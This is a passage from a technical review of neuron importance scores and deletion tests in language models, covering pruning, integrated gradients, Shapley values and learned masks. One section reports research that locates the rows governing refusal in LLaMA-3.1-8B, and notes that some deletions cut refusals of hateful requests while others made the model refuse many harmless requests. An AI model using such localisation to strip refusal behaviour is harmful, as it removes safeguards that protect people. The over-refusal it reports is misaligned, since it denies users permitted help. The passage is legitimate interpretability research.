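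Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, found a similar contrast for single weights. In OLMo-1B, the same nine weights produced the largest activation spikes in all 1,000 text samples. Zeroing weights that earlier research had identified as critical multiplied the model's perplexity by 3,663. But in five other models, zeroing weights picked by size alone had no measurable effect. The safest check is to zero each suspected neuron separately and see whether the model still works, which is practical for a few dozen neurons but slow for 300,000.

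## What other importance scores are there, and what do they cost?

Most other importance scores estimate what deleting a neuron would do, which takes less computation than deleting every neuron in turn. The score that takes the least computation uses only the weights. The rest need forward passes, or pairs of forward and backward passes, and a backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward one. Chang and colleagues timed five scores, computing each for every neuron in Pythia-6.9B on one 80-token passage. The times ranged from 0.3 seconds to 8.5 hours.

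### Weight size

The simplest score for a single weight is its absolute value, |w|. For a whole neuron, a researcher can use the length of its output weight vector or the average size of all its weights. These scores require no text and no passes through the model. But without text they can't distinguish one skill from another, and a large weight contributes little if its input is always tiny.

Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, use "neuron" to mean a single weight. They ranked the weights of image classifiers by size and by how much accuracy fell when they set each weight to zero. The top tenths of the two rankings shared at most about 25% of their weights, compared with the 10% expected by chance. Noise may explain part of the mismatch, because zeroing one weight changes few or no predictions, so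 many weights must nearly tie in the second ranking.

The largest weights do matter as a group. Some ways of altering the top tenth lowered accuracy by 45% to 80%, compared with 3% to 7% for random weights. Part of this gap arises because multiplying a large weight by a fixed factor changes it more than multiplying a small one. When Chen and colleagues zeroed the top tenth and retrained the rest, accuracy stayed 10% to 20% below the original. The lasting damage came from a narrow band around the top 0.1%, and the networks recovered almost fully from losing the others. Weight size may therefore be better for identifying a few weights to leave alone than for ranking all of them.

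How well weight size indicates a neuron's importance also depends on the training method. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) compared the average weight size of neurons in small digit classifiers with their contribution to accuracy. In networks with about 50 neurons, the two were almost uncorrelated when training didn't penalize large weights, and highly correlated when it did. Such a penalty shrinks weights that do little to reduce the error.

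### Activation times weight

Suppose a unit adds up two weighted inputs. The first input is 50 and has a weight of 0.1, so it contributes 5. The second is 0.5 and has a weight of 2, so it contributes 1. Ranking by weight size would delete the first weight, which changes the sum five times as much as deleting the second would.

Wanda, the method that Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, corrects this by including the input:

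score of w_ij = |w_ij| × ‖x_j‖

Here w_ij connects input j to output i, and ‖x_j‖ is the square root of the sum of input j's squares over all tokens. These sums come from one forward pass over 128 sequences. Wanda then deletes the same share of the weights feeding each output, starting with the lowest scores. When Sun and colleagues deleted half of LLaMA 7B's weights this way, its average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell from 60.0% to 54.2%. Deleting the weights with the smallest magnitudes instead lowered it to 46.9%. In Llama 2 70B, Wanda lowered accuracy only from 67.1% to 67.0%.

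Comparing weights only within each output worked better than comparing them across a whole layer, except in image classifiers. It also protects Wanda from the rescaling problem. Multiplying a neuron's input weights by 10 and dividing its output weights by 10 raises the input weights' scores by the same factor, so their order stays the same. The output weights' scores don't change, because the larger activation cancels the smaller weight.

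*F-WANDA* (2026) argues that some outputs should lose fewer weights than others because they affect the loss (the model's prediction error) much more and hold a disproportionate share of the stored facts. It estimates how sensitive the loss is to each output, which takes one additional backward pass.

To score whole neurons, we can apply Wanda to the matrix that holds the output vectors, where the inputs are the neurons' activations. Adding up the squared scores of one neuron's output weights gives the square of its total activation size times the length of its output vector. Chang and colleagues use nearly the same quantity, with absolute values instead of squares:

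score = (average of |h|) × (length of v)

This is the corrected score from the previous section. It needs one forward pass, and took 0.3 seconds in their timing test.

Some ways of summing weight scores leave out the neuron's activation. *Cascaded Multi-Granularity Pruning for On-Device LLM Inference in Industrial IoT* (2026) sums Wanda-style scores over a neuron's input and output weights, but multiplies both sets of weights by the size of the layer's input. A neuron whose weighted inputs always cancel could therefore have zero activation on every token and still score high. Rescaling the neuron also changes the sum, because the input and output weights enter it separately.

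In the earlier four-neuron example, A ranked first by activation on forget text. Suppose the output vectors of A, B, C and D have lengths of 0.1, 2, 1 and 0.5. Multiplying each neuron's activation by the length of its output vector gives 0.5, 1.8, 0.002 and 1.2, so B now ranks first. A drops to third because its output vector is so short that it moves the running state less than B or D does.

### From Optimal Brain Damage to activation times gradient

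Loss-based scores estimate how much a deletion would raise the model's error. Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1990), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, derived one from a Taylor series, which predicts a function's value at one point from its slope and curvature at another. They made three assumptions:

1. Training has reached a minimum of the error, so the slope is zero.
2. The effect of deleting several weights is the sum of their separate effects.
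3. The curvature stays the same all the way to zero.

This leaves one term for each weight, where c is the curvature of the error with respect to that weight:

score = c × w² / 2

A weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 100 scores 0.5, while a weight of 1 with a curvature of 0.5 scores 0.25. The smaller weight matters more because the error is much more sensitive to it. Finding the curvatures takes about as much computation as finding a gradient.

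Le Cun and colleagues tested the score on a network with 2,578 adjustable parameters that read handwritten digits. The predicted error matched the actual error until they had deleted about 30% of the parameters. Beyond that, interactions between the deleted weights became too important to ignore. *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (1993) introduced Optimal Brain Surgeon, a method that takes these interactions into account. But the matrix of interactions grows with the square of the number of units, so for a model with 300,000 neurons it would have 90 billion entries to compute. A small weight can also be essential for keeping the error low, according to the paper.

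Wanda is closely related to Optimal Brain Damage. If the error is the squared change in a single layer's output, the curvature is proportional to the sum of the squared inputs, and the Optimal Brain Damage score becomes the square of Wanda's. Wanda takes little compute because it uses only information from that layer. *Optimal Pruning for Neural Architectures using Fisher Information Distances* (2026) replaces Wanda's input size with Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight.

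The assumption of zero slope holds only on average over the training data. On a single example, changing an activation usually does raise or lower the loss. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, therefore kept the slope and dropped the curvature. If L is the loss and g is its gradient with respect to an activation h, then:

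L without the neuron ≈ L − h × g

score = average of |h × g|

As with activations, the absolute value stops positive and negative values from cancelling. A forward and a backward pass give the scores of all neurons at once. In Molchanov and colleagues' implementation, Optimal Brain Damage took 30 times as long, though they say an efficient version might be only 50% slower.

This score accounts for the length and direction of a neuron's output vector v, because g = v · r, where r is the gradient of the loss with respect to the running state. It also includes indirect effects, because the backward pass runs through all the later layers. Suppose r has length 1 and the four neurons have the following constant activations and gradients on forget text.

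| Neuron | Activation | Activation × length of v | Gradient of the loss | Estimated rise in loss after deletion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5.0 | 0.5 | −0.08 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.9 | 1.8 | −0.1 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.002 | 0.002 | −0.5 | 0.001 |
| D | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 | −0.96 |

B falls from first place to third because its long output vector points almost at right angles to anything that affects the loss. D ranks first if we ignore the score's sign, but deleting D would lower the loss, making the model better at the skill. A researcher who wants to remove the skill should keep the sign and delete A. Molchanov and colleagues found that absolute values worked better for shrinking networks, where the aim is to change as little as possible.

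Activation times gradient still treats neurons one at a time. To allow for interactions, Song, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Sparse Activation in Large Language Models*, correct the score when they switch off low-scoring neurons while a model runs. Their correction keeps the sign of the original score and adds:

½ × |h| × (length of the layer's list of gradients)

The last factor is the same for every neuron in a layer, so the correction mixes the gradient score with plain absolute activation. If all 10,240 neurons in a layer of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, had gradients of equal size, the added term would be about 50 times the original score, and the ranking would almost match a ranking by absolute activation. In practice the two rankings gave different results, so the gradients are probably far from equal. With half of Phi-2's neurons switched off, answer quality,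 measured by overlap with reference answers, was 33.2 using the corrected score, 24.1 using absolute activation and 20.2 using the uncorrected score. The intact model scored 33.9.

### Integrated gradients

A gradient measured at one point can be misleading. Suppose that raising a neuron's activation from 0 to 1 raises the probability of the right answer from 0.1 to 0.9, and that raising it further changes nothing. If the activation is 4, the gradient is zero, so activation times gradient is also zero, even though deleting the neuron would lower the probability by 0.8.

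Integrated gradients solves this by averaging the gradient over the path from zero to the actual activation. Here the gradient is 0.8 for a quarter of the path and 0 for the rest, so the average is 0.2. Multiplying that by the activation of 4 gives the correct answer, 0.8.

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, used this method to look for the neurons in BERT that express particular facts, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. Their procedure has five steps:

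1. Write several prompts that express the fact but leave the answer blank.
2. For each prompt, raise the activations from zero to their normal values in 20 equal steps, and compute the gradient of the correct answer's probability at each step.
3. Average each neuron's 20 gradients and multiply by its normal activation.
4. Keep the neurons that score more than 20% of the highest score for that prompt.
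5. Keep only the neurons that pass this test on most of the prompts, since neurons that respond to a particular wording should drop out.

They call the remaining neurons "knowledge neurons", although other researchers dispute that such neurons store facts. There were 4.13 per fact on average. This doesn't show that facts are concentrated in a few neurons, because the researchers adjusted the threshold in step 5, starting at 70% of the prompts, until the average was between two and five.

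"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" compared the knowledge neurons, which it selected with integrated gradients, with neurons selected by plain activation. The neurons selected by activation averaged 2.47 on prompts that expressed the fact and 2.24 on random ones, so their activation depended little on the fact. The knowledge neurons averaged 0.49 and −0.02. Setting the knowledge neurons to zero reduced the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, compared with 1.5% for the neurons selected by activation. This test favors integrated gradients, which uses the same probability to choose the neurons. The activation score was also a weak baseline because it had no retain set and no correction for output length.

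The published formula scales one neuron at a time, so each score equals the effect of zeroing that neuron alone. For BERT's 36,864 neurons, 20 steps and nine prompts, this would take more than 6 million runs per fact, but Dai and colleagues report 13.3 seconds. They almost certainly scaled all the neurons in a layer together, as Chang and colleagues do, which takes 2,160 runs. The scores in a layer then add up to the effect of zeroing the whole layer, and two neurons that back each other up split their joint effect.

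The method takes a lot of compute for long answers in large models. Pythia-6.9B has 32 layers, so an answer of 48 tokens takes about 30,700 pairs of passes with 20 steps. Chang and colleagues needed 43 minutes for one passage. Song and colleagues cite advice to use more than 50 steps, which would more than double the number of passes.

The score also depends on the starting value. If it is zero, a neuron that always outputs 5 gets credit for its whole contribution. The formula in *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) includes an explicit starting value, which could be set to the neuron's mean, and the constant neuron would then score zero.

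### Deleting each neuron in turn

The most direct score is the change in loss when a researcher deletes one neuron and leaves the others alone:

score = (loss without the neuron) − (loss with it)

Deleting neurons one at a time needs no gradients and makes no assumption about slopes or curvature, but it takes one forward pass per neuron, plus one for the intact model. Pythia-6.9B has 524,288 neurons, and scoring them for one passage took Chang and colleagues 8.5 hours on one graphics card. Repeating this for their roughly 500 passages would have taken almost six months, so they left the method out of their deletion test on that model. A researcher could instead pick 1,000 candidates with a faster score and delete only those in turn, which would take about a minute per passage at the same speed. This would miss any important neuron that the faster score ranks outside the top 1,000.

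Even an exact score for each neuron may not identify the best group to delete. Chang and colleagues found that the effects of deleting neurons one by one do not reliably predict the effect of deleting many together. For example, two neurons that can each compensate for the loss of the other both score zero, even if deleting both would harm the network. Testing every group is infeasible because each additional neuron doubles the number of groups.

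### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Imagine starting with every neuron deleted and restoring them one at a time in a random order. A neuron's Shapley value is the average change in performance when it returns, over all possible orders:

score = average of (performance with the neuron − performance just before adding it)

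Suppose either of two neurons is enough for a correct answer. Whichever is restored first gets a credit of 1 and the other gets 0, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5. Deleting them one at a time would wrongly score both at 0. But two neurons that are useless without each other also get 0.5 each, because the second to be restored always gets the full credit. The Shapley values are therefore the same in both cases, even though a researcher trying to remove the skill would have to delete both neurons in the first case and only one in the second.

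The exact calculation requires testing every combination of neurons, and 20 neurons already have about a million combinations. Researchers can sample random orderings of the neurons instead, but each ordering takes about as many forward passes as there are neurons. For 300,000 neurons, 1,000 orderings would take about 300 million passes.

Dixit and colleagues scored the 256 "experts" (feed-forward blocks) in the language model Mixtral 8x7B, rather than individual neurons. They computed the scores on simple arithmetic, then deleted some experts and tested the model on school maths problems. Deleting the 40 highest-scoring experts cut accuracy from about 65% to zero, while deleting the 70 lowest-scoring ones cut it by only 14%. This suggests that the scores carried over to a harder task. However, each expert contains thousands of neurons, so the results don't show which neurons matter.

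Shapley values also have a weakness for planning small edits. Many of the combinations leave out most of the model, so its output is probably nonsense. A neuron's effect in those cases may not help predict what would happen if someone deleted 1% of an otherwise intact model.

### Learned masks

A learned mask gives every neuron a gate, which is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its activation. The model's own weights stay frozen while training adjusts the gates to minimise:

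loss on the target text + λ × (sum of all the gates)

The second term pushes gates towards zero, and the first keeps a gate open if closing it would do too much harm. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. After training, a neuron's score is the value of its gate. Chang and colleagues adapted two versions of this idea from work on shrinking networks.

The simpler version, Slimming, starts with every gate at 1. It took about 12 seconds for one passage, but it tends to leave most gates partly open. This makes the scores hard to use, because the researcher has to either keep or delete each neuron.

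Hard Concrete pushes the gates towards fully open or fully closed. At each training step, it draws a random number u between 0 and 1 for each neuron and computes:

gate = σ((log(u / (1 − u)) + log m) / β)

Training adjusts the number m, and the function σ maps any value into the range from 0 to 1. A small β puts most gates near one end of that range. The method then stretches the range to −0.1 to 1.1 and sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1, so many gates become exactly 0 or 1. The method took about a minute per passage, still far less than integrated gradients.

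Because all the gates train together, a mask can capture interactions that the one-at-a-time scores miss. But training selects a small set of neurons that is enough to produce the target text, and the model may be able to produce it without them. If either of two neurons can do the same job, the mask can close one gate and keep the other open. Deleting the neuron with the open gate would then leave the other neuron able to do that job. Like activation scores, masks need a comparison with retain text to exclude general-purpose neurons.

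### Costs and blind spots

The table shows which of four problems from the previous section each score fixes. Mean absolute activation depends on a neuron's arbitrary scale, counts activations that never change, underrates rarely active neurons, and doesn't account for whether the output vector points in a direction that matters.

A "pair" is one forward and one backward pass. "With mean" indicates that the score removes the problem if the researcher measures each activation from its mean instead of from zero. "Partly" indicates that a rarely active neuron can score higher than it would by mean absolute activation, but only if the text includes tokens that activate it.

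| Score | What it needs | Cost per text | Scale | Constancy | Rarity | Direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean absolute activation | Text | 1 forward pass | No | No | No | No |
| Weight size | Weights only | None | No | No | Yes, since it ignores activity | No |
| Wanda (single weights) | Text | 1 forward pass | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Activation × output length | Text | 1 forward pass | Yes | With mean | No | No |
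| Optimal Brain Damage (single weights) | Text and correct answers | About 1 pair | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Activation × gradient | Text and correct answers | 1 pair | Yes | With mean | Partly | Yes |
| Integrated gradients | Text and correct answers | 20 or more pairs per layer and answer token | Yes | With mean | Partly | Yes |
| Deleting each neuron | Text and correct answers | 1 forward pass per neuron | Yes | With mean | Partly | Yes |
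| Shapley values | Text and correct answers | 1 forward pass per neuron, for each sampled order | Yes | With mean | Partly | Yes |
| Learned masks | Text, correct answers and a choice of λ | A short training run | Yes | With mean | Partly | Yes |

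## How do activation scores fare when the chosen neurons are actually removed?

Activation scores are more reliable for identifying the parts a model needs than the parts that can be safely removed. When researchers tested five models, deleting the parts with the highest mean activation broke all of them, but deleting the parts with the lowest mean activation usually broke them too. Ranking all layers together probably causes some of this failure, because activation size did better in a study that ranked neurons within each layer. The language models in these comparisons have at most 12 billion parameters.

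### What makes a deletion test fair

If a researcher deletes the top 1% of neurons by some score and the model fails, other sets of the same size might have done just as much damage. The researcher therefore also needs to delete random neurons in a separate test. A random set drawn from the whole network differs from the chosen set in depth as well as score, and damage to an early layer affects every later one. A layer-matched control avoids the difference in depth by deleting the same number of random neurons from each layer as the chosen set has there.

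The control neurons should also match the chosen ones in size, but the right measure of size depends on the claim being tested. To show that a relative score finds neurons specific to maths, a researcher should compare those neurons with others whose activations are equally large. That control would be useless for testing mean absolute activation itself, because it would remove the difference in activation being tested. For that test, it is better to match neurons by the length of their output weight vectors.

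A few random sets may not be enough for a reliable comparison. Eswar and colleagues deleted 5% of LLaMA-3.1-8B from the bottom of a random ranking and, in a separate test, 5% from the top. The two ends of a random ranking are equivalent, yet perplexity averaged over three rankings was 5,647 in one case and 101 in the other.

A good test also deletes neurons from both ends of the real ranking. Deleting the top shows whether a score finds neurons that the model needs, and deleting the bottom shows whether it misses any. The bottom is the harder test because a score can pass the top test by placing only a few critical neurons in the top 5%, while a single critical neuron misplaced in the bottom 30% can break the model.

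The test should use different text from the text that produced the scores, ideally from another source. For example, *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* tested detectors that use the activation of one attention unit to recognise prompts that ask a model to find a domain name or IP address in a record. In Qwen3.5-9B, one detector had an AUC of 1.000 (perfect separation) on new prompts from the same source, but 0.285 on records that another institution had collected, where guessing would score 0.5. Detectors that used whole attention heads scored at least 0.971 on those records in all five models.

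### What to put in the neuron's place

Almost all the tests below set activations or weights to zero. This favours mean absolute activation, which measures how far activations are from zero on average. Replacing activations with their means would instead favour variance. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only zero ablation, so their ranking of methods might differ with mean ablation.

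Zeroing a neuron can also harm the model by giving later layers an unusual value. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* proposes replacing the neuron's activation with the constant that harms the model least, so any remaining damage can't be due to a badly chosen constant. Another remedy is to retrain the model after the deletion so that it adapts, but it may then relearn what it had lost.

### When the rest of the model makes up for the loss

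A model can work almost normally after losing a part that contributed to its output, because later layers compensate. Researchers call this self-repair, or the hydra effect. Suppose an early neuron adds 2 to the model's score for the right answer, and a later neuron is inactive whenever that answer is already well ahead. Without the early neuron, the later one becomes active and adds 1.5. The score falls by only 0.5, so the deletion test captures a quarter of the early neuron's normal contribution.

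Some repair happens without a backup neuron because most transformers rescale the running state to a standard length before each layer uses it. For example, if the state has two entries, 3 and 4, its length is 5, and rescaling to length 1 turns the 4 into 0.8. Deleting whatever produced the 3 reduces the length to 4, so rescaling turns the 4 into 1 instead.

A researcher can exclude self-repair by holding all later activations at their normal values during the deletion. In the first example, this would show the full drop of 2. This method measures what the neuron normally contributes, while ordinary deletion tests whether the model still works without it. Someone who wants to remove a skill needs the ordinary deletion test, and may have to delete the backup too.

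Parts of the same layer can also compensate for each other's removal. In *Structure is not mechanism*, Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) studied rows of the matrix that holds the output weight vectors. These rows aren't neurons, but the same problem arises. In DNABERT-2, a model trained on DNA, deleting one row raised the loss by 0.022 and deleting another raised it by 0.006, but deleting both raised it by 2.04.

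In SmolLM2-1.7B, a small language model, deleting one row raised the loss by 287%, and deleting another raised it by 2%. Deleting both also raised it by only 2%, so deleting the first row did substantial damage only while the second was present. A separate implementation gave the same values, which makes a programming error less likely. Tzanakakis and colleagues don't explain the result.

Deletion tests can identify more than one valid set of components. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* compares two ways to find the attention heads that a retrieval task needs. One tests heads mainly one at a time, and the other builds a group by repeatedly adding the head whose removal does the most additional harm. In each model, the second method's group included only 3 to 5 of the first method's 20 heads, but removing either set did equal damage.

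### Deleting both ends of the ranking

Eswar and colleagues made the broadest comparison. They ranked the rows of all the attention and feed-forward matrices in five models, then deleted between 5% and 90% of the rows from either end of the ranking. They computed the scores on one part of a collection of Wikipedia articles and measured perplexity on another.

The attribution scores include integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts from the model's output and works backwards, dividing the credit for that output among the units of each layer. Another ranking averages the ranks from these two methods. The table gives perplexities for LLaMA-3.1-8B, which has a perplexity of 10.6 when intact. The last column shows how closely rankings based on 8 and 128 passages agree, where 1 means an identical order.

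| Ranking | Lowest 5% deleted | Lowest 30% deleted | Highest 5% deleted | Stability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 5,647 | 762,286 | 101 | – |
| Weight size | 91,800 | 1,050,000 | 21,800 | – |
| Wanda, summed over each row | 77,800 | 360,083 | 38,100 | 0.9998 |
| Mean activation | 4,175 | 139,874 | 715,000 | 0.994 |
| LRP | 71 | 830 | 611,000 | 0.913 |
| Integrated gradients | 13 | 98 | 653,000 | 0.965 |
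| Average of the last two | 13 | 66 | 3,260,000 | 0.945 |

Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so guessing evenly among them would give a perplexity equal to that number. A model with a perplexity near or above it has stopped working, and differences between such high values are not very informative.

Deleting the 5% of rows with the highest mean activation destroyed this model as thoroughly as deleting the 5% with the highest attribution scores. Deleting the 5% with the lowest mean activation did about as much harm as deleting random rows, while deleting the lowest 5% by integrated gradients did almost no harm. When the lowest 10% were deleted, the model's average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 58.4% with integrated gradients and 27.7% with mean activation, compared with 67.1% for the intact model.

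Mean activation did even worse in Qwen3-8B. Deleting the 5% of neurons it ranked lowest raised perplexity from 18.6 to 304, while random deletions raised it to 35 and 91, and deletions chosen by integrated gradients raised it to 22.

Gemma-3-12B was an exception. Removing the 10% of its rows with the lowest mean activation left perplexity at exactly 19.0 and accuracy at 69.2%, whereas choosing the rows by integrated gradients raised perplexity to 57. This suggests that the rows with the lowest mean activation were idle. Gemma 3 also processes images, so they may belong to its image encoder, which is inactive when the input is text. An activation score would easily find such rows, but that wouldn't explain why the attribution scores missed them. Removing 20% by mean activation destroyed this model too.

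The two most stable rankings, from Wanda and mean activation, were also poor guides to which rows to delete. Wanda's ranking got worse with more data. Deleting the 30% of rows it ranked lowest gave a perplexity of about 197,000 when the scores came from 8 passages and 360,000 when they came from 128. A ranking can be stable because it reflects something fixed, such as the typical scale of a layer, and measuring that more precisely doesn't help identify which rows to delete.

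Eswar and colleagues summarise each score as the perplexity after deleting its top-ranked rows minus the perplexity after deleting its bottom-ranked rows. They argue that this cancels any general disruption from zeroing, because both ends get the same treatment. But the difference mostly reflects the larger perplexity. Weight size has a wider gap than mean activation (976,135 against 790,875), even though deleting its bottom-ranked rows left perplexity over seven times as high as deleting mean activation's. Reporting the two perplexities separately is more informative.

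### How much of the failure comes from comparing layers?

The audit puts rows from every layer and every kind of matrix into one list. This puts mean activation at a disadvantage because it tends to grow with depth and isn't on a common scale for attention and feed-forward rows.

The audit's controls suggest that the choice of layers matters a great deal. Eswar and colleagues counted the rows that each attribution method had removed from each layer of LLaMA-3.1-8B, then removed the same number from that layer at random. At 30%, perplexity was 459 with LRP's layer counts and 1,301 with those of integrated gradients, both far below the 762,286 for random rows from the whole model. LRP's choice of rows did worse than random rows with the same layer counts (830 against 459), while that of integrated gradients did much better (98 against 1,301). The researchers didn't run this control for mean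 activation or rank rows by mean activation within each layer, so we can't tell how much of that method's failure is due to its choice of layers.

Song and colleagues ranked activations within each layer. They switched off the same share of feed-forward neurons and attention heads in every layer, choosing which ones separately for each token. The table shows answer quality, measured by overlap with reference answers, with half of the units switched off. Their own score, labeled "Corrected", adds a term based on activation size to activation × gradient.

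| Model | Intact | Activation size | Activation × gradient | Integrated gradients | Corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-2 | 33.9 | 25.3 | 22.5 | 23.4 | 29.6 |
| Gemma 2B | 10.7 | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 8.0 |
| MobiLlama 0.5B | 5.5 | 2.9 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 26.5 | 13.6 | 4.2 | not reported | 24.5 |

Here activation size beat both uncorrected attribution scores in every model. Taking the absolute value of activation × gradient didn't change this. The corrected score was best throughout, which suggests that gradients help once the score includes activation size.

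The order was different when only 10% of the units were switched off. Activation × gradient then beat activation size in three of the four models. In Llama 3 8B, for example, it scored 20.7 and activation size scored 15.0. This is probably because a gradient predicts the effect of a small change well but becomes unreliable when half of the units are switched off at once.

The two studies differ in more than how they handle layers. Song and colleagues chose which neurons to switch off separately for each token, so a neuron only had to be dispensable for that token. Their quality scores are also noisy. Phi-2 scored better with a tenth of its neurons switched off using the corrected score (36.7) than it did intact. A direct test would rank the same neurons by mean absolute activation, once across the whole network and once within each layer, and delete the same number each time.

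### Do the most active parts matter more than the largest?

The strongest evidence for activation scores concerns the very top of the ranking. Tzanakakis and colleagues tested 22 models, 16 trained on text and 6 on DNA. In each model, they picked a row with an extreme activation, based on its maximum rather than its mean. They compared the effect of deleting it with the effect of deleting five random rows from the same layer and the five other rows with the largest weights. They chose all the rows before deleting any, so the results could not influence the selection.

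| The active row did more harm than… | Row halved | Row set to zero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the median random row | 18 of 22 models | 20 of 22 models |
| the median row with large weights | 20 of 22 models | 19 of 22 models |

Chance alone would give about 11 of 22. Zeroing a row with large weights raised the loss surprisingly little, typically by about 0.1%. Activation therefore identified important rows that weight size missed. This agrees with the audit, where deleting the top of the activation ranking caused large damage.

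But zeroing the active row changed the loss by anything from −0.8% to +699%, and in most models it had little effect. The median advantage over zeroing random rows was only 0.88 percentage points.

One experiment tested whether removing rows with higher activation does more damage, using 36 rows within one layer of SmolLM2-1.7B and repeating the test in GENERator, a DNA model. Each row's score was its peak activation divided by a typical value for its layer. Among rows scoring below 5, a higher score didn't predict more damage. Above 5, the score predicted the order of damage well in SmolLM2 (a rank correlation of 0.975) and moderately in GENERator (0.639). There were still large errors in SmolLM2, where removing the row with the second-highest score raised the loss by 2.2%, while removing the row with the fourth-highest raised it by 287%.

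This pattern may explain why the two ends of an activation ranking perform so differently. A few extreme units stand out, but the ranking carries little information about the ordinary units that make up most of a layer. But the evidence for mean absolute activation is indirect, because the study used peak values and tested output entries instead of neurons.

In GENERator, zeroing the most active row raised the loss from 6.39 to 8.75. Zeroing it only at the first position raised the loss to 8.72, and zeroing it everywhere else had almost no effect. Ranking by mean activation could miss a unit like this, because one position in a long text contributes little to the mean unless its activation is huge.

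High activity isn't always a sign of importance either. Wang and colleagues found that their vision-language model did slightly better without its most frequently active neurons.

### Finding the rows that control refusals

Damaging a model in general is easier than changing a specific behaviour, so Eswar and colleagues looked for rows that make a model comply with harmful requests. They measured its leaning towards refusal by comparing its scores for opening words such as "Unfortunately" with those for words such as "Sure". They then used LRP and integrated gradients to find rows that pushed towards compliance more on harmful requests than on matched harmless ones, and penalised rows that were important for ordinary text. Deleting the rows that still ranked highest should make the model refuse.

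The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that LLaMA-3.1-8B refused after rows chosen with LRP were deleted. The control is the average result for three random sets, each with the same number of rows per layer as the LRP set.

| Topic of the request | Share of rows deleted | Chosen rows | Layer-matched random rows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hate | 2% | 81.4 | 27.4 |
| Crime | 2% | 92.6 | 26.4 |
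| Adult content | 1% | 49.8 | 4.3 |
| Medical | 10% | 76.8 | 0.3 |
| Legal | 10% | 56.0 | 0.5 |

The choice of rows within each layer clearly matters here, unlike in LRP's general ranking. But removing enough rows to block medical or legal requests also left the model unable to solve school maths problems. For hate and crime, accuracy on those problems fell by 22 to 34 percentage points. The model also refused 57% to 88% of a set of difficult harmless requests, up from 30%.

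LRP and integrated gradients both produced refusals, but their top 1% of rows overlapped by only 3% to 6% (shared rows divided by all rows in either set).

Deleting the rows with the highest mean activation had the opposite of the intended effect, reducing refusals of hateful requests from 48.8% to 12.4%. The comparison with attribution scores was unequal, because those scores contrasted harmful requests with harmless ones and mean activation did not. A relative activation score would have been a fairer comparison, but the audit didn't include one.

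### When activity and need point to different units

Even a score that uses two kinds of text may not find the units that a task needs. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* ranked attention units in five models, once based on activations and once based on deletion. The two rankings had the same top unit in only one model. In three models the top units were different but in the same head, and in the fifth they were in different heads.

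Requiring both rankings to pick the same top unit is a strict test when a head has 128 or more units, several of which may be nearly tied. The paper suggests that some units carry overlapping versions of the same signal, so either ranking could pick any of them. It also reports only one run per model.

The mismatch is deeper in Qwen3-8B, where the unit whose deletion did the most harm was a poor sign of whether the model was performing the task. A detector based on that unit had an AUC of 0.665, hardly better than the average of 0.633 for random units in the same head, while a detector based on the whole head reached 1.000. An activation score would therefore have given little reason to select the unit.

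### Planting a sentence and deleting a memorised one

In most deletion tests, nobody knows in advance which neurons hold the information. Chang and colleagues got around this by planting information in neurons they had chosen. They used 156 sentences about things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data ended, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. For each sentence, they picked a small random share of the output weight vectors and fine-tuned only those until the model had memorised it. They then counted how many of the corresponding neurons they could find using each score.

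In a second test, they looked for the neurons behind passages that the models had memorised in their original training. Each model received 32 tokens of a passage and had to produce the next 48. After deleting the neurons chosen for one passage, they checked how much of it the model had forgotten and whether it still remembered the others.

The "Activations" score multiplies a neuron's mean absolute activation, taken while the model predicts the tokens it has to reproduce, by the length of the neuron's output weight vector. The table gives results in percent for the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. In the planting test shown here, 0.1% of the neurons held the sentence.

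| Score | Planted neurons found, picking 0.1% | Planted neurons found, picking 0.5% | Target passage forgotten, deleting 0.5% | Other passages forgotten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard Concrete | 48.5 | 86.7 | 53.2 | 10.5 |
| Slimming | 48.3 | 73.9 | 45.1 | 7.0 |
| Activations | 21.6 | 52.5 | 25.5 | 6.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 18.0 | 30.2 | 30.3 | 2.1 |
| Deleting each neuron | 16.5 | 26.6 | 25.9 | 2.5 |
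| Random | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The two learned masks, Hard Concrete and Slimming, did best. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, deleting the 0.5% of neurons that Hard Concrete selected made the model forget 57.7% of the target's tokens, compared with 26.8% for Activations. Chang and colleagues attribute the masks' success to training all the gates together. That explanation fits the poor result from deleting neurons one at a time.

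Activations ranks last of the five methods, but the detailed results are more mixed. In both Pythia models, it found more planted neurons than integrated gradients did when the sentence was planted in 0.1% of the neurons. It found fewer when the sentence was planted in 1% of the neurons and the scores picked 1%. The planting test may also favour activation scores. In ordinary gradient descent, the change to a neuron's output vector is proportional to the neuron's activation, so the most active planted neurons probably accounted for most of the learning.

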